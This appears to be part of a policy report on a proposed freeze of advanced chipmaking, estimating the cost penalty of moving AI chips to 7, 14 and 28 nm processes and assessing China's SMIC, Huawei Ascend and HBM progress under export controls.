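If governments closed the advanced fabs and designers moved today's AI chips to older processes, the same computing, including electricity, would cost about a third more at 7 nm, twice as much at 14 nm, and roughly three to four and a half times as much at 28 nm. This increase would happen once. Costs would then fall again from the higher level, mainly through better design, because old processes get cheaper only slowly.

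### Buying a chip and running it

The yearly cost of a chip has two parts, the purchase and the electricity:

yearly cost = P ÷ L + W × h × c × e

P is the chip's purchase price and L is the number of years it stays in use. W is its power draw in kilowatts, h the hours it runs each year and e the price of a kilowatt-hour. The factor c covers cooling and losses in the power supply, so a value of 1.2 means 20% extra electricity. Dividing the result by the number of operations the chip performs in a year gives the cost of one operation.

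An H100 that costs $26,000 and runs constantly for five years costs $5,200 a year to own. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and 20% overhead, its 700-watt draw adds about $740 a year for electricity, an eighth of the total. But much of the purchase price is Nvidia's profit, which doesn't depend on the process. The chip's components probably cost a little over $2,000, or less than $500 a year, which is less than the electricity. A rollback changes manufacturing cost and power use, so the comparisons below leave profit out.

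### The CSET model of 2020

In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann modelled the cost of the same amount of computing on processes from 90 nm to 5 nm, the newest at the time. They wrote the report at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to inform American export controls.

Khan and Mann started from TSMC's investment in its fabs and estimated how much of that capital each wafer used up in 2020. They then assumed that this capital made up about 25% of the wafer's price on every process. A TechSpot article, *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, gives their results for the four newest processes:

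| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital used up per wafer | $993 | $1,494 | $2,330 | $4,235 |
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

The chip in the last row has the same number of transistors on every process and covers about 600 square millimetres at 5 nm. A 5 nm wafer provides about 71 of these chips, while a 16 nm wafer provides only 12. But the 16 nm wafer is so much cheaper that each 16 nm chip costs only 39% more than its 5 nm equivalent.

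CSET concluded that using older AI chips would raise overall costs at least tenfold. Most of that increase has to come from electricity. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a study of specialised data-centre chips, reports that between 90 nm and 16 nm the silicon cost of a given computing speed fell by a factor of 2.5, while the energy per operation fell by a factor of 8.8. Going back to 90 nm would therefore raise energy costs by a much larger factor than silicon costs, and operators would pay for the energy every year. Combining these figures with those in *Defying Moore* gives about a 20-fold difference in energy per operation between 90 nm and 5 nm, but only about a fivefold difference between 28 nm and 5 nm. The tenfold claim is plausible for 65 nm and older processes, but it looks too high for 28 nm and much too high for 14 nm.

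Soon after CSET published its wafer prices, Jones (2020) criticized them in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*. CSET had depreciated everything at 25.29% a year, but according to Jones, TSMC writes off equipment over five years and buildings over ten, so a 90 nm line had no equipment left to write off by 2020. Jones, who sells a competing cost model, judged CSET's prices too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by an order of magnitude.

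Later estimates for advanced processes are close to CSET's. Epoch AI puts a 5 nm wafer at $16,000 to $19,000 in 2024 and 2025, a 4 nm wafer at about $18,500 and a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives $10,000 for 7 nm in 2018 and $3,000 for 28 nm in 2014. Prices for older processes are less certain. Khazraee and colleagues used $7,600 for 28 nm and $11,100 for 16 nm, more than twice the other estimates.

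### Did transistors stop getting cheaper at 28 nm?

If the cost of a transistor hasn't fallen since 28 nm, a rollback to that process would hardly raise the cost of silicon. Zvi Or-Bach claimed in 2014 that the cost had stopped falling at 28 nm, and he later cited Milind Shah of Google, who told a 2023 conference that it had stayed flat with each generation since. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah's figures showed a slight increase since 2012 in the cost of 100 million gates (the small circuits that carry out logic). Or-Bach runs MonolithIC 3D, a company that develops chip stacking as an alternative to shrinking transistors, so he has an interest in the claim. In *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm*, a post on the company's blog, Sekar (2016) based the same claim on cost estimates from the consultancy IBS.

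Other series show a clear fall in cost per transistor. In CSET's model, the same transistors became 30% cheaper between 16 nm and 7 nm. *Defying Moore* estimates that the cost halved between 12 nm and 3 nm, with nearly all of the fall before 5 nm. Live in the Future, a website that compiled prices partly from HWCooling and IBS, shows a fall from $2.77 per billion transistors at 28 nm to $0.97 at 3 nm.

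Much of the disagreement is about how tightly designers pack transistors. Live in the Future divides the wafer price by the density published for each process, but large AI chips don't reach those densities on newer processes. At 5 nm, the published density is 171 million transistors per square millimetre, while the H100 has 98 million. The table also applies the website's wafer prices to the densities of real Nvidia chips.

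| Process | Wafer price | Cost per billion transistors at published density | Cost at the density of an Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $3,000 | $2.77 | $3.25 (GTX 980) |
| 16/12 nm | $4,600 | $2.25 | $2.51 (V100) |
| 7 nm | $10,000 | $1.55 | $2.16 (A100) |
| 5 nm | $16,000 | $1.32 | $2.30 (H100) |

For chips like Nvidia's, transistors became about a third cheaper between 28 nm and 7 nm and then stopped getting cheaper. At Epoch AI's more recent price of $18,500 per wafer, the H100's figure would be $2.66 per billion transistors. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make the fall since 28 nm look larger. They also exclude silicon lost to defects.

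Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, does count those losses. Bajarin estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 on TSMC's planned A16 process, but is more confident that costs rise than in the exact figures. Live in the Future also reports a cost increase, of 22% at 2 nm. Both sides of the dispute can therefore agree that the newest processes no longer make transistors cheaper, and that their remaining benefits to buyers are mostly higher density and lower power.

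### One H100-equivalent at 7, 14 and 28 nm

Suppose a designer wants to match one H100 on an older process, keeping its tensor cores and short number formats and changing only the transistors. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres and runs at 1.83 GHz. Older Nvidia chips show what density and clock speed each earlier process allows: the A100 for 7 nm, the V100 for 14 nm (its 12 nm process belongs to the same generation) and the GTX 980 for 28 nm.

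At 14 nm, the H100's circuits would take up 3.8 times as much area. They would also run at 1.53 GHz, so the designer would need 1.2 times as many of them:

814 mm² × 3.8 × 1.2 ≈ 3,700 mm²

*Defying Moore* implies that the same work takes 1.4 times as much energy at 7 nm as at 5 nm, and 2.3 times as much at 12 nm. Moving to 28 nm raises energy use by a further factor of 2.2, based on Khazraee and colleagues' data.

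The cost estimate uses wafer prices of $18,500, $10,000, $4,600 and $3,000 and assumes that 70% of each wafer ends up in working chips. At 4 nm, the logic silicon then costs about $300. Logic makes up 13–14% of component spending in Epoch AI's data, so all components together would cost about $2,250. Memory stays the same at every process, while packaging and the remaining parts grow with the area of the logic. Electricity again costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 20% overhead.

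| | 4 nm (H100) | 7 nm | 14 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic silicon | 814 mm² | 1,600 mm² | 3,700 mm² | 9,200 mm² |
| Full-sized dies needed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Power | 700 W | 990 W | 1,630 W | 3,600 W |
| Cost of logic silicon | $300 | $320 | $340 | $560 |
| Cost of all components | $2,250 | $2,770 | $4,170 | $7,960 |
| Electricity over five years | $3,680 | $5,220 | $8,560 | $18,910 |
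| Total over five years | $5,930 | $7,990 | $12,730 | $26,870 |
| Compared with 4 nm | 1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.5 |

The silicon costs almost the same from 4 nm back to 14 nm. A rollback raises costs because the extra silicon needs packaging and power. At 28 nm, packaging and other parts would cost about $6,000, more than ten times as much as the silicon. That figure is one of the least certain in the table, because designers might find cheaper ways to package 11 dies than scaling up Nvidia's single-die packaging. If packaging cost no more than it does today, the total cost at 28 nm would be 3.6 times the H100's.

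Electricity prices barely affect the comparison. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the last row becomes 1.4, 2.2 and 4.7. Sellers' profits don't change it much either. If every process carried the same percentage markup as the H100, the ratios would be 1.2, 1.9 and 3.7.

Energy use matters more. Dally credited new processes with only a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency from 28 nm to 5 nm, half of what the table assumes. At that figure, the 28 nm system would draw 1,750 watts and cost 2.9 times as much as the H100. Gwennap, in *It's Getting Hot In Here*, similarly describes the efficiency gains from new processes as minor and cites Nvidia's rising power limits. The table overstates the older system's power use by scaling up all of the H100's 700 watts, although the memory would draw the same power whatever process the logic used. But it understates the cost of that power by leaving out the data centre's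 buildings and electrical plant, which have to grow with it.

Designers can save some of the extra energy by running the chip more slowly, since a lower clock speed allows a lower voltage. Khazraee and colleagues modelled a neural-network chip that had to run at about 606 MHz on every process to keep its response time short. The chip needed 0.9 volts at 28 nm but only 0.615 volts at 16 nm, and the 28 nm version used 2.7 times as much energy per operation. For Bitcoin mining, where response time doesn't matter, both versions could run at about half their normal voltage, and the 28 nm version used 2.1 times as much energy. AI training doesn't need quick responses either, but doing the same work with slower chips would require packaging even more silicon.

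Their full cost model, which includes servers, power and data-centre costs, provides a check on the table. In that model, going from 28 nm to 16 nm made neural-network computing 2.5 times cheaper, compared with 2.1 times for a similar step in the table.

All this assumes that arithmetic is the bottleneck. A 14 nm chip can use the same high-bandwidth memory as a 4 nm chip, so work limited by memory bandwidth loses less performance on the older process. *Defying Moore* estimates that a full-sized 5 nm chip would run large language models at most 2.6 times as fast as a 12 nm chip with the same memory bandwidth, whereas the table implies a 4.5-fold difference in arithmetic per unit of area.

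Real chips on older processes would also need new designs. Khazraee and colleagues found that a neural-network chip designed for 65 nm and moved to 16 nm with few changes cost 34% more to own and run than one designed for 16 nm. A move of only one generation added 6%. Moving an H100 design to an older process would presumably cause similar problems. But design work is cheaper on older processes. In the same study, developing the neural-network chip cost $8.6 million at 16 nm and $4.3 million at 28 nm.

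### How an old process gets cheaper

The biggest saving comes when a fab has finished writing off the cost of its machines. TSMC writes off a fifth of that cost each year, so from the sixth year the machines add nothing to the cost of a wafer. Jones says that manufacturing cost then falls by more than half. This saving happens only once for each set of machines. TSMC also keeps part of it, which is why its older processes tend to earn higher margins than its newest ones.

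Customers seem to have received only a small price cut on 5 nm wafers so far. CSET's estimate for 2020 was about $17,000 per wafer, and Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025 is $17,500. These estimates imply that the price fell 3% or 4% a year after inflation. If Jones was right that CSET's figure was too high, the real fall was smaller.

Fabs have mostly paid off their existing 14 nm and 28 nm lines, so a rollback wouldn't bring this saving again and might even reverse it. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world produced about 3.8 million wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025, of which the four largest AI chip designers used roughly 460,000. Given the areas in the table, the same AI chips would have needed about 2 million wafers at 14 nm or 5 million at 28 nm. Manufacturers would have to equip new lines for much of that output, and the cost of wafers from those lines would include the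 new machines for five years.

Yield improves with experience, but each improvement adds less than the last. On a process with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 800-square-millimetre dies work, by the standard formula for random defects. Halving the defects raises this to 67%, which gives 49% more working chips per wafer. The next halving adds 22%, and the one after that 11%. Manufacturers have already made most of these gains on processes as old as 14 nm and 28 nm, and there is even less to gain on smaller dies.

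Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* discusses the experience curve, a pattern researchers have found in dozens of industries, in which costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. At constant yearly output, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If a fab has run a process for ten years and every doubling cuts costs by 20%, the next 20% cut takes ten years, or about 2% a year, and the one after that takes twenty. A rollback would speed this up for a while, because output on the old processes would jump.

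Faster machines are probably the most durable source of savings. Gwern quotes an industry analyst who said that fabs improved their yields in the 1980s and turned to throughput in the 1990s. Throughput rose roughly 7% a year, from about 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s to 40 or 50 by 2003. Toolmakers could keep raising it under a rollback unless the rollback also restricted research on their machines. Wafer prices would fall more slowly than throughput rose, because machines are only part of a wafer's cost.

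Together, these sources might make wafers on an old process 2–5% cheaper each year at first, with smaller yearly reductions later. This would directly save buyers little, because logic silicon is a small part of what they pay for.

### How many years would a rollback undo?

A loss in level can be converted into years of progress:

years lost = ln(cost increase) ÷ ln(1 + yearly improvement)

Epoch AI puts the yearly improvement in hardware at 49%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt rose by 34% a year, almost entirely because chips became more efficient.

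| Newest process allowed | Rise in hardware cost | Years lost | Rise in power | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 1.2 times | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.2 |
| 14 nm | 1.9 times | 1.5 | 2.3 times | 2.9 |
| 28 nm | 3.5 times | 3.2 | 5.1 times | 5.6 |

If the baseline for hardware improvement is a slower 30% a year, the first set of losses becomes 0.8, 2.3 and 4.8 years. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a 3 nm process, so measuring from them instead of the H100 would probably add a little to each figure.

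These losses are much smaller than the age of the processes suggests. TSMC began mass production at 28 nm more than a decade ago, but computing on that process would cost less now than it did then, because designers would keep what they have learned since. That knowledge explains much of the 37-fold advantage in cost-effectiveness that Epoch AI found for the GB300 over the P100, a 16 nm chip from 2016. Making a modern design on a 16 nm process would raise hardware costs only about twofold.

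The delay for AI developers therefore depends on what governments ban. Banning only EUV lithography would set developers back about a year, since manufacturers could still make 7 nm chips with DUV machines. Banning every process that TSMC counts as advanced would rule out 7 nm too and set them back between one and a half and three years.

Hardware could keep improving after the rollback, because improvement comes mostly from design, software and packaging, which would remain unrestricted. If hardware on the old process improved by 20% a year, compute would return to its pre-rollback cost after about one year at 7 nm, three and a half years at 14 nm and seven years at 28 nm. If chip designs were also frozen, recovery would take much longer, because nearly all of it would have to come from cheaper wafers and packaging.

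## How far could Chinese fabs get without the most advanced tools?

Without EUV machines, Chinese fabs have reached about the transistor density of TSMC's 6 nm process, and they could probably match its 5 nm process around 2028. Density has been rising by about 9% a year, but Huawei's AI chips are improving faster because Huawei is adding shorter number formats and more silicon. Huawei still produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, mainly because China is short of high-bandwidth memory.

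China is the closest thing to a real test of a freeze. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China in 2018 and tightened the restrictions in 2022, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Huawei also lost access to TSMC in late 2020. The test is imperfect because Chinese companies have smuggled in foreign parts and followed methods that other companies had already proved. In a worldwide freeze, they would have fewer foreign parts to smuggle and fewer proven methods to follow.

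### Printing fine patterns with older light

Pitch is the distance from the centre of one line in a pattern to the centre of the next. A DUV machine can print pitches down to about 80 nm in a single exposure. N+3, the newest process from SMIC, China's leading fab company, needs a pitch of only 32 nm for some lines.

SMIC gets there by patterning the same layer repeatedly. The machine first prints a set of widely spaced bars. The fab coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the bars. When it removes the bars, two thin lines remain for each one, so the pitch has halved. Using those lines as the bars for a second round halves the pitch again:

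final pitch = printed pitch ÷ 2^(number of rounds)

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined cross-sections of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip. They inferred that SMIC prints bars 128 nm apart, then halves the spacing twice to make transistor fins 32 nm apart.

Each round adds coating, etching, cleaning and inspection, and the fab usually needs further exposures to remove unwanted parts of the lines. These steps take machine time and can introduce defects. If a process needed 20 extra steps and each one ruined 1% of the chips, the fab would lose 18% of its output. The patterns from separate exposures also have to line up, and small variations in the film change the width of the lines. In N+3's lowest wiring layer, the lines alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide.

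### What SMIC can make

Ahmad and Wagner measured the density of SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's 6 nm process, which uses some EUV. The 3 nm process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, 2025), another teardown, also found N+3 well short of commercial 5 nm processes.

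The spacing of transistor gates and the height of standard circuit cells are each 9.5% smaller in N+3 than in its predecessor, N+2, which makes N+3 about 22% denser. Huawei's first N+2 phone chip came out in late 2023 and its first N+3 chip in late 2025, so density rose by roughly 9% a year.

Ahmad and Wagner think a further process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm. It would probably need two rounds of patterning on more of the wiring layers. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend AI chip on N+4 in late 2028. If no other chip uses the process sooner, density will have grown by only about 7% a year since N+3. After that, SMIC could reach perhaps 164 million by moving power wiring to the back of the chip, but this would cost much more than a company with EUV would pay for the same density.

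Density is also a poor guide to energy efficiency. Apple's low-power phone core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple also has better core designs, so its better process explains only part of this gap.

Nobody outside the companies seems to have measured SMIC's yield on N+3. 3DTested quoted TechInsights as expecting "significant yield challenges". At the defect rate Epoch AI assumes, only 35% of the dies for Huawei's Ascend 950 would work, so a wafer would supply about 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips.

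SMIC doesn't publish a price for these wafers. If they cost $10,000 each, as TSMC's 7 nm wafers do, the logic in each Ascend 950 would cost about $400. At twice that price, it would cost $800. Per unit of computing speed, that is roughly three to five times the cost of the logic in an H100, but it is at most 4% of the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the better version of the chip. Poor yield therefore affects how many chips Huawei can make much more than it affects what each one costs.

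Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At a 35% yield, they would take some 43,000 wafers, about a tenth of what the four largest Western designers used at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025. But Huawei has to share SMIC's advanced lines, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the shortage of capacity on them as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026).

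But supply is growing. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC will make 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. The Chinese government has also directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to another company, Hua Hong, so controls aimed only at SMIC will become less effective.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

The table combines specifications from Huawei, Epoch AI and ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) with the Nvidia figures from earlier sections. Speeds are in trillions of 8-bit operations per second, except for the Ascend 910C, which has no built-in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

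| Chip | Available | Speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 781 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about $20,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | about $20,000 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 (planned) | 2,000 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | unknown |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 (planned) | 4,000 | unknown | 14.4 TB/s | unknown |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | $26,000 |
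| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4,500 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | $40,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | about 17,500 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | about $70,000 |

The 910C's price is inferred from IFP's finding that Nvidia's H200 has 32% more processing power than the 910C but only 16% more per dollar. The 910C must therefore cost about 12% less than an H200, or around $20,000 if a B300 costs $40,000.

The Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping four years earlier. A B300 provides a little over twice as much computing per dollar as a 950DT at 8 bits, and 3.4 times as much at 4 bits. But the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei's disadvantage is much smaller for inference than for training.

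Epoch AI predicted that Nvidia's best chip would be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Huawei has since brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027 (杨, 2026, *2026华为全联接大会*). If Huawei keeps to that date, Nvidia's best chip will be closer to 9 times as fast for most of the year.

Comparing peak speeds makes Huawei's chips look better against Nvidia's than they are in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

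### How fast have Huawei's chips improved?

How far Chinese fabs could get depends mostly on how one counts number formats. The table compares later chips with the 910C, which Huawei began selling in a large system in March 2025. Yearly rates are in brackets.

| | Speed × bit length | Speed in 8-bit work | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 0.64 times (−23%) | 1.3 times (+16%) | 1.25 times (+14%) |
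| 960DT | 1.3 times (+13%) | 2.6 times (+60%) | 3 times (+73%) |
| 970 | 2.6 times (+29%) | 5.1 times (+55%) | 4.5 times (+50%) |

The 950DT is a step backward from the 910C by the measure Epoch AI uses for its 49% trend, speed times bit length. It has 40% less logic silicon than the 910C because Huawei switched to smaller dies. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC. Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through another company before the supply stopped. The 910C that analysts took apart also contained South Korean memory, so it wasn't really a product of China's restricted supply chain.

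For developers who can train in 8 bits, the 950DT is 28% faster than the 910C at about the same price, or 16% a year. This is probably the fairest estimate of how much Huawei has improved price-performance under export controls so far. It is based on one pair of chips and two rough prices, and it includes the one-time gain from adding 8-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's chips have had since 2022.

Huawei's plans are more ambitious. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of the company's chairmen, promised to double computing speed with each yearly release, which would make the 970 four times as fast as the 950 in about two years. Epoch AI expects N+4 to add only about 20% to density, so most of the increase has to come from larger dies or more of them per chip. If the price rose in proportion to the amount of silicon, speed per dollar would grow by about 10% a year.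 If Huawei charged only twice as much for a 970 as for a 950DT, speed per dollar would grow by 41% a year. Huawei could charge that little because silicon is such a small part of the price.

Huawei's other route to density is LogicFolding, its name for stacking one layer of logic on another. Huawei plans to use it only in phone chips until 2030, when the first Ascend chip with it is due. By 2031, the company wants to match the density of a 1.4 nm process, but it counts the transistors in every layer against the area of one. Ahmad and Wagner note that counting the same way gives a 2026 AMD chip a density of 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 295 million for Huawei's 2031 target.

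Chinese companies seem to be preparing for stacking. China's share of sales at Besi, the Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips and performs 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, about 1.7 times as many as a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Any chip can communicate with any other at full speed.

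SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as the Blackwell rack, and uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity would cost about $2.5 million, compared with nearly $8 million for the chips alone. A country that can build enough power plants can afford the extra electricity.

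The optical links use a noticeable part of the power. A new Huawei system with 4,096 Ascend 960 chips uses 5,500 optical units of a new type instead of 48,000 conventional modules. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts (董静, 2026, *华为全联接大会*), or about 134 watts per chip.

Larger systems also need a different kind of network. Huawei's design for 8,192 chips puts 64 in a rack, joins 16 racks into a pod and connects eight pods. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, so programmers have to keep the heaviest communication between nearby chips. Huawei says its new network raises the share of peak speed that a 100,000-chip cluster can use from 20% to 35%, which would provide 75% more useful computing from the same chips (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*).

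The systems are smaller than Huawei first announced. In 2025, Xu promised a system with 15,488 Ascend 960s, nearly four times as many as in the version Huawei presented in September 2026. The 950 system it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the planned maximum. But sales are growing. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), compared with just over 300 a year earlier.

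### Why memory is the tighter limit

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, whose memory is about two generations behind the best.

In 2026, Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will be enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, even if each has 96 gigabytes instead of 144. Another 750,000 chips will use slower memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in total that year, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million.

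SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its monthly wafer starts for HBM from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. HBM uses three or four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM (CNAS, *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, 2026), so this expansion takes a lot of capacity away from phones and computers. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM, around 1% of Nvidia's output.

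Newer Ascend chips won't necessarily increase the total computing power Huawei can produce while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. The 960DT has twice the 8-bit speed of a 96-gigabyte 950DT but uses three times the memory. If Huawei put all its HBM into 960DTs with their full memory capacity, it would produce a third less computing power than if it kept making the 96-gigabyte 950DT.

CXMT's ordinary DRAM is closer to the competition. Ahmad and Wagner found it in some Kirin 9030 phones. Its density was typical of a process one generation older than the one Samsung used for the same phone. CXMT began mass production on a newer generation in September 2026, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Better ordinary DRAM should also help CXMT make HBM, but it still has to stack the dies with a good yield.

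By 2030, the memory shortage could be much less severe. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China would start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### China's EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine. According to TrendForce (2025), the prototype was finished in early 2025 and can generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The team includes former ASML engineers and used components from older ASML machines.

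The optics are one of the hardest parts. EUV light doesn't pass through glass lenses, so the machine focuses it with extremely precise mirrors. Only the German company Zeiss can make good enough mirrors, and the Chinese team is struggling to copy them, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*.

The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Even then, a first working chip would be far from mass production, which needs machines that run reliably day and night. ASML delivered its first demonstration machines to research centres in 2006, and chipmakers began large-scale production with EUV only around 2019. China can probably move faster because it knows the approach works and has machines to copy.

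In 2026, Epoch AI expected Chinese EUV machines to arrive only after 2030 and SMIC to remain at 5 nm-class density until at least then. Huawei's September 2026 roadmap, which runs to the Ascend 980 in 2029, fits this forecast because it relies on faster data movement instead of smaller transistors. The first possible sign of EUV in Huawei's plans is a sharp rise in phone chip density that it expects in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner think this rise could come from some use of EUV, a third layer of logic or more aggressive DUV patterning.

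### Do the controls hold China back or push it forward?

Epoch AI and IFP think the controls are holding China back. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and it blames the controls for the slower chips and the low output. IFP estimated that China would make only 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

The opposing view is that the controls have given Chinese companies customers they would never have won otherwise. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers before the controls. Now it needs SMIC, and its orders help pay for SMIC's learning. Huawei's software is benefiting similarly. In September 2026, the company said outside developers made up 61% of the people working on its AI software platform, outnumbering its own staff for the first time.

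SMIC's profits are weaker evidence for this view than they look. Its profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, *Global Times*), but the company attributed its better-than-expected sales to products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which mostly use older processes.

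The two readings are compatible. The controls probably made China's chip industry more self-sufficient than it would have been, while leaving China with fewer and worse chips than it could have bought. Relaxing the controls now might not reverse the gain in self-sufficiency. The industry observers in Ma's article consider the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whatever the United States does, and IFP argues that selling Nvidia chips to China wouldn't slow its push for self-sufficiency.

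A freeze would affect any country outside it in some of the same ways that export controls affect China. However, China's progress under the controls is probably faster than the whole world's would be under a freeze, because part of China's progress is catching up. For instance, on-chip memory cells shrank by 19% between N+2 and N+3, but N+2's cells were unusually large.

### If China joins a freeze, and if it doesn't

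MIRI's draft assumes that China is a founding member. Inspectors would then monitor SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as well as TSMC, and the research restrictions would probably cover LogicFolding and the EUV project. The EUV project would be hard to inspect without Beijing's help, because it operates in secret and isolates its teams from one another.

China's lag in chipmaking also affects which freeze it would accept. A worldwide limit of 2 nm wouldn't constrain SMIC for years, because even its possible N+5 process would be less dense than TSMC's current 3 nm process. China could keep catching up while TSMC was held at the limit. A ban on EUV alone would favour China even more, since it would close Taiwan's best fabs and leave SMIC's open. American negotiators might prefer to freeze each country at its present level, but that would require China to agree to stay behind permanently.

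If China stayed out of the freeze, it would gain only slowly under a process ceiling elsewhere, because Nvidia could keep improving its designs and making many more chips than Huawei. China would become the main source of new AI chips if the freeze were instead a production stop elsewhere. In Epoch AI's optimistic memory scenario, Huawei would make roughly 20 million H100-equivalents between 2026 and 2030, slightly less than Nvidia makes in 2026 alone.

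That is a small share of the world's computing power but enough to violate a halt on training. A cluster of 100,000 Ascend 950s running at 35% of its peak 8-bit speed could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, roughly 45 times what Nvidia used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. Huawei already makes enough chips for several such clusters each year.

The other countries could slow China down by withholding equipment. SMIC makes N+3 with machines it bought before 2022 and some Chinese ones, so it still depends on foreign spare parts and servicing. Cutting these off would probably limit its output before it limited its designs. It would also give China a stronger reason to finish its own machines, which might begin to matter around 2030 if a freeze without China lasted that long.

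## Could unconventional hardware get round a freeze?

Unconventional hardware probably couldn't get round a freeze for training large models, at least within five years. Older fabs could make most of the six main alternatives to ordinary digital chips, so a rollback wouldn't rule them out. But no one has trained a large model on any of them. Their main potential benefit is also saving electricity, which at current prices is only about an eighth of the cost of owning and running an H100.

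### The room left in ordinary chips

Nearly all chips today use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could ever become. They started from Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing one bit must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A reliable transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times as much. The chip also has to charge the wires between transistors:

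energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

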